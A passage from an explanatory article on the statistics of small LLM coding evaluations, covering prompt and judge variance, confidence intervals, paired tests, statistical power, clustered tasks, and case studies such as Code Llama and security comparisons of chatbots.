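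Scores also depend on the versions of Python and its libraries. For example, `from fractions import gcd` works in Python 3.8 but fails in 3.9, which removed that function. Version 2.0 of pandas, a popular data-analysis library, removed the `append` method for tables. A model trained mostly on older code is more likely to use such functions, so updating the test environment can lower its score even if its answers stay the same.

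### Human and model judges

Studies often use people or another language model to judge qualities that tests can't easily measure, such as whether code is readable or an explanation is clear. Human judges don't always agree, even on narrow questions. Romanou and colleagues had three experts judge whether a typo or similar change had removed information needed to answer a question, and the experts' raw agreement was 89%.

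The choice of model judge can affect scores more than repeating the same judgment does. Messing had three models judge whether 141 chatbot responses were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements between judges about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Repeating the same judgment accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the original cost. Using the same three judges with five prompts and eight repetitions would reduce the error by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

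The wording and format of a judge's prompt can also affect its scores. *JudgeSense* (2026) gave 25 model judges two equivalent instructions for each of 880 items. On all four kinds of task, judges agreed with themselves less often across the two wordings than across repeats of an identical prompt. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), one judge's results varied by at most 0.6 points across three temperatures but by more than 5 points when the format of its prompt changed. The effect was different with another judge, so the size of the effect for one judge doesn't reliably predict its size for another. Neither study evaluated ordinary code generation, and the figures may be different for judgments of code.

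### Is a fixed prompt and scorer fair?

A fixed prompt and scorer give every model the same conditions, but this doesn't always make the comparison fair. A wording that lowers every model's score by five points leaves the differences between models unchanged, but if it lowers one model's score more than another's, the comparison depends on the wording. In Haase and colleagues' results on originality, about a quarter of the prompt-related variance came from prompts affecting models differently.

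Scoring rules can have the same effect. The constructed example below again uses models A and B from the twenty-task study. Each model has given one answer per task, and only the scoring changes. The strict extraction rule runs the whole response as a program, while the lenient one extracts the code first and runs only that. The extended tests add unusual inputs to the basic ones.

| Extraction rule | Tests | Model A | Model B |
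|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Basic | 14 of 20 (70%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Strict | Extended | 10 of 20 (50%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Lenient | Basic | 14 of 20 (70%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Lenient | Extended | 10 of 20 (50%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |

Model A always returns plain code, so the extraction rule doesn't affect it, but four of its programs fail on unusual inputs. Model B puts a sentence of explanation before four of its working programs, so the strict rule rejects them, and two of its programs fail the extended tests. Depending on the rules, A leads by three tasks or trails by three, even though the same rules apply to both models in every row.

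Real models also differ in how they respond to the same change. Romanou and colleagues reported that, on six sets of multiple-choice questions, paraphrasing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's average accuracy by at most 0.4 points and GPT-5's by as much as 5.7. A fixed prompt is easier to defend if it is the one people will use, as when a company chooses a model for a product with a fixed prompt.

How researchers choose the prompt can also favor one model. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the best-scoring prompt often changes between evaluations, especially with a small budget. Suppose researchers try five equally good wordings on model A and keep the highest score. If each score has a standard deviation of 5.2 points, as for GPT-4.1 on 20 LeetCode problems, the highest of the five will on average be about 6 points too high. If they then run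 model B once with the winning prompt, the selection will have inflated only A's score, even though both models received the same prompt.

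## How much a score from a few tasks can tell

Even with a fixed prompt and scorer, a score of 14 out of 20 contains both prediction noise and data noise. In the twenty-task study, this noise is too large for the results to show which model writes better code.

### Splitting the variance in two

Suppose researchers draw tasks at random from a large pool, and a model solves each task with its own probability p. Let μ be the average of p over the pool, which is the score the researchers want to know. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, a single answer to a randomly drawn task has a variance of μ(1 − μ). Subtracting and adding the average of p², written E[p²], splits this variance into two parts:

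$$\mu(1-\mu) = \underbrace{\left(E[p^2]-\mu^2\right)}_{\text{data variance}} + \underbrace{\left(\mu-E[p^2]\right)}_{\text{prediction variance}}$$

The first part is the variance of p, which measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty. The second is the average of p(1 − p), which measures how much the model's answers to the same task differ. Averaging R answers per task divides only the second part by R, while averaging over N tasks divides both parts by N:

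$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p) + \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{R}\right)$$

More tasks therefore reduce both kinds of noise, but more runs reduce only prediction noise.

If every repeat of the study uses the same N tasks, their difficulty no longer varies between repeats. The model answers each task independently, so the variances of the answers add up, and the score of a single run has a variance of

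$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)$$

For example, a model might have p = 0.5 on half of the tasks, always solve a quarter and always fail a quarter. With 20 tasks, only the 10 with p = 0.5 add to the sum of p(1 − p), which is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. Dividing by 20² = 400 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 7.9 percentage points for a single run. The last column below adds the effect of drawing new tasks.

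| Tasks | Runs | Standard deviation, same tasks | Standard deviation, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 7.9 points | 11.2 points |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5 points | 8.7 points |
| 20 | 10 | 2.5 points | 8.3 points |
| 20 | Unlimited | 0 | 7.9 points |
| 500 | 1 | 1.6 points | 2.2 points |

Running 20 tasks 25 times each takes as many answers as running 500 tasks once. But when the score is used to estimate performance on new tasks, its standard deviation is 8.1 points with 20 tasks, compared with 2.2 with 500.

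### Estimating prediction noise from two runs

A single run can't separate the two parts, but two runs are enough for a rough estimate. If k of the N tasks are solved in only one of the two runs, the estimated standard deviation of a single run's score is √(k/2)/N. For five such tasks out of 20, that is again 7.9 points.

Estimating run-to-run variance from total scores alone is much less reliable than estimating it from the results on each task. Wang simulated five runs of 100 tasks, each with p = 0.5, and estimated the variance of a run's score in both ways. The estimates from the five totals had about 500 times the variance of those from individual tasks. The advantage of task-level results is smaller when the model almost always passes or almost always fails most tasks, but they are still the better basis. Readers can't make the task-level estimate if a paper publishes only its totals.

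### What repeated runs add

Zhou and colleagues measured both parts of the variance on their 99 LeetCode problems. For GPT-4.1, the data variance was 0.188 and the prediction variance 0.055, so even unlimited runs would have reduced the variance of a single-run score by a factor of only 1.29. The median factor across models was 1.34, which would make a confidence interval 14% narrower. The interval would shrink most for Gemini 3 Flash, by 23%.

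At temperatures above 0.3, or on a set with more tasks of middling difficulty, repeated runs would probably help more.

Messing found a similar pattern on MMLU. With the same number of model calls, asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from adding questions first and then prompt wordings.

New tasks usually cost more than new answers, however. If a task costs c_task to create and an answer costs c_answer, Zhou and colleagues calculate that the most precise design for a given budget uses

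$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{E[p(1-p)]}{\mathrm{Var}(p)}\cdot\frac{c_\text{task}}{c_\text{answer}}}$$

runs. On their problems, five runs would be the best choice if a task cost about 88 times as much as an answer. A researcher who spends an hour writing and testing each task easily exceeds that ratio.

### These tasks, or tasks like these?

A report from the US standards institute NIST, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected score on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is its expected score on the wider population of similar questions. Evaluators often report an average without saying which of the two it estimates.

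*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a model always solves half of a benchmark's problems and never solves the rest. A single run measures the model's accuracy on that benchmark exactly. But if the benchmark consists of 20 problems drawn at random from a pool with the same mix, the score estimates generalized accuracy (accuracy across the whole pool) with a standard deviation of 11.2 points.

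If a company wants to know how well a model does on 20 recurring programming jobs and tests it on all of them, only prediction noise matters, which is the variation between runs on the same task. The company can make this noise as small as it likes by running each job enough times. A paper that uses 20 tasks to argue that model A writes better Python also has to account for the noise that comes from which tasks were chosen.

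Ye treats a comparison of two models on a published benchmark as a question about those problems, which suits the claim that model A does better on HumanEval. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, treats the benchmark as a random sample, which suits the claim that A is better at Python. Kotawala argues that otherwise the gap is a fixed quantity that needs no test, but this leaves out prediction noise. Even on a fixed set of tasks, a single run gives only an estimate of each model's expected score.

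Treating all the answers from repeated runs as one large sample gives the wrong uncertainty, both for the score on the same problems and for the score on new ones. Zhou and colleagues had 495 answers from GPT-4.1, five for each of 99 problems. A 95% interval that treats these answers as independent is 8.6 points wide. The correct width is about 4.1 points for the same 99 problems and 18.2 points for new ones.

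### Confidence intervals for 14 and 11 out of 20

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. The usual method relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. For an observed score $\hat p$, the interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}}$$

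If a model solves all 20 tasks, the square root is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if the model could never fail. But a model that solves 90% of such tasks would get a perfect score in 12% of studies (0.9²⁰). If a model solves 19 of 20 tasks, the interval extends to 105%. The formula fails because it calculates the uncertainty as if the observed score were the true one.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found both problems in real results from a 20-question test. Models, including snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had to spell out strings of letters using one tool per letter.

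They also ran simulations to measure how often such intervals miss the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1, then simulated 200 evaluations per rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). With 100 questions, the 95% normal-approximation intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller evaluations did worse. Intervals from the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results at random, were also too narrow.

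Two alternatives worked well at all four sizes. The Wilson interval includes every true rate θ for which the observed score would be at most 1.96 standard errors away, with the standard error calculated from θ instead of from the observed score. Solving for θ gives

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2N}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}+\frac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{N}},\qquad z=1.96$$

Suppose a model scores 20 out of 20. If its true rate were 90%, the standard error would be 6.7 points and the observed 100% would be 1.5 standard errors away, so the interval includes 90%. The interval excludes 80% because the observed score would be 2.2 standard errors away, even with the larger standard error at that rate.

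The second method is Bayesian. It treats every success rate as equally likely before the study and updates this distribution with the results. After c successes and f failures, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + c, 1 + f), and its middle 95% is the interval. For 20 tasks, the two methods agree to the nearest percentage point:

| Tasks solved | Normal approximation | Wilson | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
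| 11 of 20 | 33% to 77% | 34% to 74% | 34% to 74% |
| 14 of 20 | 50% to 90% | 48% to 85% | 48% to 85% |
| 19 of 20 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% | 76% to 99% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 84% to 100% |

Model A's 70% is therefore compatible with a true success rate from 48% to 85%. If the tasks were drawn at random and the model answered each one once, this range already includes prediction noise.

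Later simulations support the Wilson interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends it for pass-or-fail scores on 15 to 100 tasks and warns against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 tasks. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 tasks.

### Comparing A and B task by task

The intervals for A and B overlap widely, but overlap isn't a good test of the difference, because both models attempted the same tasks. If the 20 tasks were unusually easy, both scores are probably too high, and much of that error cancels out when we subtract one from the other. A paired comparison takes advantage of this:

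$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

The covariance is positive if the two models tend to do well on the same tasks. Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that it comes only from each task's expected scores. Chance variation in one model's answers is independent of chance variation in the other's, so pairing reduces data noise but not prediction noise.

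The total scores, 14 and 11, don't contain enough information for a paired comparison. Suppose the task-level results are as follows:

| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves | 9 | 5 |
| A fails | 2 | 4 |

The 13 tasks on which the models had the same result are no evidence of which is better. If the models were equally good, each of the other seven tasks would be equally likely to favor A or B, and the chance that A wins at least five of them would be (21 + 7 + 1)/128, or 0.227. The test also counts equally large leads for B, which doubles this to p = 0.45, so two equally good models that disagreed on seven tasks would show a gap at least this large almost half the time.

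This is the exact McNemar test, also called the sign test. With seven disagreements, its p-value falls below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if one model wins all seven, because a 6–1 split gives p = 0.125. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of 45 scenarios about what agents have permission to do, points out that with five or fewer disagreements, the exact test can't find a significant difference, however large the true one is.

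Arawjo prefers a less strict version called mid-p, which counts half the probability of the observed split. It gives p = 0.29 for the example and would count a 5–0 split as significant (p = 0.03), but it can't detect a difference with four or fewer disagreements.

The models could still differ substantially even though the p-value is 0.45. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 12 points in B's favor to 40 points in A's, using the Bonett–Price method, which Arawjo recommends for paired pass-or-fail results. In Arawjo's simulations, this method was more reliable in the worst cases than the Bayesian paired method that Bowyer and colleagues had proposed.

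### How many tasks would be enough?

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a difference of a given size if it exists. If the models disagree on a share d of tasks and the true gap is δ, the number of tasks needed for 80% power at the 0.05 threshold is approximately

$$N = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. In the running example, d is 7/20, or 0.35, which gives these numbers for single runs:

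| True gap | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points | about 1,090 |
| 10 points | about 270 |
| 15 points | about 115 |
| 20 points | about 60 |

Twenty tasks are far too few to reliably detect gaps like these. If A's true lead were 10 points, an exact paired test on 20 tasks would detect a difference in about 5% of studies. B would score higher than A in about 17% of studies and tie in another 11%. If the true lead were 15 points, the lead in the observed scores, the test would detect it in about 10% of studies.

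The number of tasks needed depends heavily on how often the models disagree. If A and B disagreed on only 15% of tasks, about 110 tasks would be enough to detect a 10-point gap. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) describes a case in which a 3-point gain on questions about videos was stronger evidence of a real difference than a 3.5-point gain on the same number of questions, because the systems compared for the 3-point gain disagreed less often.

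Some common tools make it easy to get this calculation wrong. For two models with success rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30 between their results, Kotawala calculates that a study needs 1,028 tasks. A researcher can arrive at 515 instead by taking the number of tasks per model from a standard calculator for independent groups and then adjusting it for the correlation. Kotawala found this problem with G*Power and an R package, among others. The calculators give correct results for independent groups, but the adjustment leaves out the noise from one of the two models.

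Large benchmarks can also be too small to detect the gaps people want to measure. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, but four of the nine gaps between neighboring models in its top ten were too small to detect with 80% power. Zhou and colleagues couldn't separate 12 of the 15 neighboring pairs in their ranking of 16 models.

### Pairing and averaging together

Repeated runs do little to narrow the interval around a single model's score when tasks vary widely in difficulty, but they can help much more in a paired comparison. Pairing has already removed much of the data noise, so prediction noise makes up a larger share of what remains. Miller's formula for the number of tasks includes both parts:

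$$N = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}\left(\omega^2+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{R_A}+\frac{\sigma_B^2}{R_B}\right)$$

Here ω² is the task-to-task variance of the true gap between the models, σ² is each model's prediction variance, and R is its number of runs. Miller derives the formula for a paired analysis, though Kotawala describes it as unpaired.

Suppose models A and B each have a prediction variance of 0.125, as in the earlier example where half of the tasks have p = 0.5. Prediction noise then contributes 0.25 to the total paired variance of 0.34. Running each model five times per task instead of once reduces the number of tasks needed to detect a 10-point gap from about 270 to 110, and running each ten times reduces it to 90. Unlimited runs would still leave about 70, because the models' relative strengths differ between tasks.

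Wang illustrates the combined effect on HumanEval's 164 tasks. For a model that solves half of the tasks, a single score has a standard error of about 4 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error about 1.4 times as large, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives the difference needed for p < 0.05, about 11 points. The table compares this with other ways of analyzing typical pairs of models:

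| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per task | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per task | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

A study can't reliably detect a true difference that only equals the threshold in the last column, because the observed difference will fall below that threshold by chance about half the time. For 80% power, the true difference has to be about 1.4 times as large, which turns 2 to 4 points into roughly 3 to 6.

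The gain from repeated runs also depends on the models and settings. Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. On CRUXEval, a set of questions about what short programs do, prediction noise was the larger of the two at a temperature of 0.8 but the smaller at 0.2. This helps explain why Wang is more optimistic about repeated runs than Zhou and colleagues, whose main estimates are for single models at a temperature of 0.3.

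A model with a lower average score can sometimes suit a user better. In one of Wang's examples, model A has a 10% chance of solving each task on any attempt, while model B always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. B has the higher pass@1 (50% against 10%), but A's pass@k approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows, while B's stays at 50%. Averaging can also make a very small difference statistically significant if the difference is consistent across tasks, so researchers still have to judge whether it is large enough to matter.

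### Lowering the temperature moves the noise

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, although doing so takes much less compute than running every task many times. The exception is a study of the model at that lower temperature.

To show why, he uses true-or-false questions on which the model's chance of being right at temperature 1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The data variance is then 1/12 and the prediction variance 1/6. At temperature 0, the model always gives the more probable answer, so it is always right on half of the questions and always wrong on the rest. The prediction variance falls to 0 and the data variance rises to 1/4. When a single run is used to estimate performance on a wider population of questions, the total variance is therefore 1/4 at both temperatures, but at temperature 0 extra runs can't reduce it.

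Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. When the chance of being right is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average rises from 67% at temperature 1 to 75% at temperature 0. Programs are much longer than one-word answers, so these numbers don't apply to code, but Wang found the same kind of shift on CRUXEval. The total noise was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, although the larger of its two parts at one temperature was the smaller at the other.

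### Five variants of one scenario

The calculations so far assume that the tasks are independent. Small studies often break this assumption by including several variants of each scenario, such as the same login form in five programming languages. A model that gets the scenario wrong will probably fail all five variants, so the second failure adds less information than the first.

If the results for two variants of a scenario have a correlation of ρ, writing m variants of each scenario multiplies the variance of the score by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Suppose model A's 20 tasks were really four scenarios with five variants each:

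| Correlation between variants | Equivalent number of independent tasks | Standard error of a 70% score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10.2 points |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 17.7 points |
| 1 | 4 | 22.9 points |

Repeated runs of the same task are related in the same way, which is why Zhou and colleagues' interval for 495 answers was too narrow for new problems.

Miller estimates the correlation from the data. Starting from the ordinary squared standard error, he takes every pair of tasks in the same group, multiplies their deviations from the average score, and adds the products:

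$$\mathrm{SE}^2_\text{clustered} = \mathrm{SE}^2+\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{\text{groups}}\ \sum_{i\neq j}(s_i-\bar s)(s_j-\bar s)$$

Here s_i is the score on task i and $\bar s$ is the average over all tasks. If the model tends to solve or fail whole groups of tasks together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. In tests with Anthropic's models, it became about three times as large on DROP, which asks several questions about each text passage, and nearly twice as large on MGSM, which translates each math question into several languages. It grew by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test, so the size of the increase is hard to guess in advance.

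The correction also matters for comparisons between models. If A's five wins over B were all variants of one scenario and B's two wins were variants of another, the result would be closer to one win each than to five against two. When Kotawala accounted for questions on the same subject in MMLU-Pro, the number of unresolved gaps between neighboring models rose from four to six, out of nine.

Researchers can also keep related tasks together when they resample the data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with paraphrases, drawing whole questions at random instead of individual wordings. But four scenarios are too few for any method to reveal much about new ones. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, intervals based on the clustered standard error were also too narrow for small evaluations. Only a Bayesian method that modeled the differences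 between groups gave the right coverage at all sizes.

### Hand-picked tasks

A score on a sample of tasks generalizes to the population of interest only if the sample is random or at least resembles a random one. In most small studies, researchers choose tasks that seem interesting, are easy to test, or gave an earlier model trouble. These choices can make the score systematically too high or too low, and a confidence interval doesn't account for that bias.

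Suppose a model solves 80% of text-processing tasks and 50% of all other tasks, and programmers need the two kinds equally often. Its true success rate is 65%. If researchers find text-processing tasks easier to write and make them 80% of the study, the expected score is 74%. With 20 tasks, the 95% confidence interval will probably be wide enough to include 65%. With 500 tasks, it will run from about 70% to 78% and miss the true rate. Adding tasks chosen the same way narrows the interval around the wrong value.

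A paired comparison has the same weakness if the chosen tasks suit one model better than the other. More elaborate statistics don't solve the problem either. Keller and colleagues analyzed 22 language models on three benchmarks with mixed models, which jointly estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty. When a mixed model fits the data well, it can estimate generalized accuracy more precisely than a simple average, but it can't estimate how a language model would do on kinds of tasks that the benchmarks don't include.

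A simple selection rule doesn't guarantee a random sample. Zhou and colleagues used the 100 most recent free problems on LeetCode, which prevented them from choosing problems that favored a particular model. But they took every problem from one period instead of drawing at random from many, so they call it an idealization to treat the problems as a sample from a wider population. They therefore also report intervals for the fixed set, which don't depend on how they chose the problems.

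## Comparing model sizes and families on few tasks

Many small studies test whether a larger model writes better code than a smaller one, or whether a new model beats the one it replaced. The true gap is often only a few percentage points, which is hard to detect even with all 164 HumanEval tasks.

### Code Llama at four sizes

*Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) tested Meta's code models with 7 billion (7B) to 70 billion parameters. The scores below come from one greedy answer per task. The Instruct models had extra training in following instructions.

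| Size | HumanEval | Tasks solved, of 164 | MBPP | HumanEval, Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 33.5% | 55 | 41.4% | 34.8% |
| 13B | 36.0% | 59 | 47.0% | 42.7% |
| 34B | 48.8% | 80 | 55.0% | 41.5% |
| 70B | 53.0% | 87 | 62.4% | 67.8% |

The paper gives only totals, so readers can't run a paired test on these models, but they can compare the gaps with those between other models. *Eval-Arena* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) applied the sign test to thousands of pairs of models. On HumanEval, the smallest significant gap was 4.9 points and the largest non-significant gap was 9.8. Whether a gap between these values is significant depends on how often the two models disagree.

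Code Llama 34B led the 7B model by 15.3 points and the 13B model by 12.8, so both leads are very likely real. The 13B model led the 7B model by only 2.5 points, or four tasks, and the 70B model led the 34B model by 4.2. In Eval-Arena, gaps that small were not significant for any pair of models.

HumanEval pass@1 alone would not have shown that the 13B model is better than the 7B one, but it probably is, because it scored higher on other measures in the paper. It led by 5.6 points on MBPP. Its pass@10 on HumanEval was 69.4%, against 59.6% for the 7B model, and its pass@5 on introductory APPS problems was 23.7%, against 10.8%.

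Among the Instruct models, the 34B version solved two fewer HumanEval tasks than the 13B version but scored 7.6 points higher on MBPP. Researchers who used only HumanEval might have concluded that increasing model size beyond 13B doesn't help.

### The effect of doubling a model's size

*Eval-Arena* also reports a signal-to-noise ratio for each benchmark, which measures how clearly the benchmark separates a model from one half its size. According to the project's README, copied on Ecosyste.ms' *Eval Arena* page, the calculation takes two models from the same series, with sizes between 7B and 70B, and divides the gap in their scores by the standard deviation of that gap. It then divides the result by the number of doublings between the two sizes. The published figure is the median over such pairs.

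Code Llama 34B led the 7B model by 15.3 points on HumanEval. The standard deviation for a paired comparison on this benchmark is typically about 4 points, so the lead is about 3.8 standard deviations. Going from 7B to 34B takes 2.3 doublings, so the lead is about 1.7 standard deviations per doubling of model size.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Smallest significant gap | Largest non-significant gap | Signal-to-noise ratio per doubling |
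|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 4.9 points | 9.8 points | 1.12 |
| HumanEval+ | 164 | 6.7 points | 9.8 points | 0.50 |
| MBPP | 378 | 3.7 points | 5.8 points | 1.98 |
| DS-1000 (data-science code) | 1,000 | 1.5 points | 3.4 points | 3.00 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.9 points | 0.8 points | 13.24 |

If doubling a model's size really improves it by 1.12 standard deviations, the difference on HumanEval will be significant only about 20% of the time, and the smaller model will score higher about 13% of the time. On MBPP, the difference will be significant about half the time.

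The README attributes most of the differences between benchmarks to the number of tasks. MBPP has a higher ratio than HumanEval even though its tasks have more errors. One of the project's developers inspected the ten most suspicious MBPP tasks and found that seven were wrong. On HumanEval+, some larger models scored below smaller ones from the same series, including in the Claude 3 series. On MBPP+, which has more tasks, the models in every series ranked in order of size.

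The ratio is proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so it would be only 0.39 for 20 tasks like those in HumanEval. Doubling the model's size would add about one solved task on average. The smaller model would score higher in roughly 27% of studies and tie in another 16%. If each doubling kept adding the same amount, a study would need a gap of about seven doublings to detect a difference with 80% power, such as the gap between a 7B model and one with about a trillion parameters.

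*Signal and Noise* (2025) uses the same term for a different ratio, in which the noise is the random change in a model's score between training steps. Its values aren't comparable with those in the table.

Newer models can be just as hard to tell apart. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 scored 0.6 points higher than GPT-4.1-mini and came out ahead only 57% of the time when the researchers resampled the problems.

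### Four chatbots and nine tasks

*Ocassionally Secure* (Elgedawy, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and Google's Bard and Gemini on nine parts of an online shop, such as user registration, product search and checkout. Eight researchers acted as developers who wanted Python code. They requested revisions until the program ran and met a list of requirements, or until they were too frustrated to continue. In one of the two personas they used, they told the model that secure code was very important.

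| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bard | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working programs, ordinary persona | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Working programs, security persona | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Average revisions, ordinary persona | 6.4 | 3.4 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Average revisions, security persona | 5.8 | 8.7 | 7.6 | 5.1 |
| Vulnerabilities found by hand, ordinary persona | 18 | 17 | 22 | 12 |
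| Vulnerabilities found by hand, security persona | 9 | 12 | 15 | 20 |

The nine tasks support only the conclusion that the two GPT models produced working programs more often than Bard. Bard failed at least six tasks with one or both personas, and the GPT models failed none. If we count each task once, an exact paired test gives p = 0.03. Gemini failed four tasks, for which the same test gives p = 0.125.

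These results may also depend on how many revisions the researchers were willing to try. They gave up on the failed tasks after 10 to 16, but one of GPT-4's successes took 18.

The study's results are not enough to rank GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With the ordinary persona, GPT-4 needed fewer revisions than GPT-3.5 on five tasks and more on two. With the security persona, it needed fewer on three and more on six. Neither difference is close to statistically significant.

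The vulnerability totals are misleading because the researchers counted vulnerabilities only in working programs. Gemini's 12 vulnerabilities with the ordinary persona came from six programs, or two per program, the same rate as for GPT-3.5. With the security persona, Gemini's total rose by 67%, though the paper reports a rise of almost 40%.

An automated search with CodeQL found 17 issues in GPT-3.5's programs, 16 in GPT-4's and four each in Bard's and Gemini's. One of the most common was leaving a web server's debug mode on. A model can repeat the same mistake in every task, so these counts are weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated mistakes.

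Google also changed its model while the researchers were collecting data, from November 14 to December 20, 2023. It updated Bard on November 16 and 21 and replaced it with Gemini on December 6. The results for Bard may therefore combine several versions, and the researchers could not go back and test the old model. They tested Gemini last, when they had more practice with the tasks, so we can't attribute its improvement over Bard to the model alone.

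To check reliability, Elgedawy and colleagues generated one new answer to each original prompt and rated how similar it was to the first. No model was clearly the most consistent. A single repeat can't separate the effect of a model update from ordinary variation between runs.

### Three generations of C++ programs

Vulnerability rates can be much more stable when a study has hundreds of tasks. In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models 851 programming-competition tasks and generated three C++ solutions per model and task at temperature 1. They ran the programs with sanitizers, which detect errors such as memory violations and integer overflow while a program runs.

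| Source | Programs flagged by sanitizers | Lowest and highest rate in one set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 8.6% | 8.2% and 8.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.6% | 8.5% and 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 9.8% | 9.5% and 10.0% |
| Human programmers | 2.6% | 2.2% and 3.0% |

Each model's rates varied by at most 1.8 points between generations, so sampling can't explain the gap between the models and the human programmers. The models' rates are too close together to rank the models.

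The rates were stable largely because each generation had about 700 programs per model that compiled. If the underlying rates were unchanged but each study had only 20 programs from the models and 20 from people, the models' programs would trigger no more errors than the human ones in about 29% of studies.

Another tool, ESBMC, gave less stable results. It searches for inputs that would cause an error, including inputs that no test uses. The share of programs it flagged varied between generations by 2.1 points for Gemma, 4.2 for Llama and 7.6 for Qwen. ESBMC reached a verdict on only 40% of programs, so these rates are based on fewer cases. It also has a time limit, and two runs with the same configuration gave different results for 537 programs. Some of the variation may therefore have come from the tool.

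### Do larger models vary less?

A larger model's score may vary less only because it solves nearly all the tasks. Pairs of models from the same provider in Zhou and colleagues' data allow a rough check. The providers don't publish the models' sizes, but the first in each pair is presumably the larger. The standard deviations below, calculated from the paper's variances, are for a single run of 99 problems.

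| Model | Average score, detailed prompt | Standard deviation, detailed prompt | Standard deviation, minimal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 2.3 points | 2.3 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59.0% | 2.0 points | 2.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.3% | 2.1 points | 1.5 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.6% | 1.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7% | 2.0 points | 2.2 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 69.1% | 2.6 points | 2.6 points |

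Only the Gemini pair shows a clear advantage for the larger model, which also scored much higher. Prediction noise made up 34% of the total variance for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 30% for Flash-Lite with the detailed prompt. The larger model therefore seems to have had fewer borderline tasks, with no sign that its answers were steadier after accounting for its higher score.

Wang found a similar pattern across many benchmarks. The noise in a comparison of two similar models depends mainly on their accuracy, and is much lower when they solve 90% of the tasks than when they solve half. A larger model can vary more than a smaller one if it sometimes solves hard tasks that the smaller one always fails.

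Using a larger model also doesn't seem to reduce the effect of rounding errors. *Beyond Reproducibility* compared four Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, and found that their token probabilities shifted by similar amounts.

There is little evidence for coding agents. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a test with 32 web applications, the standard deviation of grades across three runs was about 0.025 for both Claude Opus 4.8 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6, and 0.004 for Claude Fable 5. But with only three runs each, two equally variable models would differ by this much about one time in 20, and Fable 5 stood out only after the researchers had compared several models. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) used 52 runs per pairing but only one task.

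None of these studies ran a more direct test, which would be to sample one family of open code models many times at each size and compare their variation on tasks of equal difficulty.

### Choosing the best of many models

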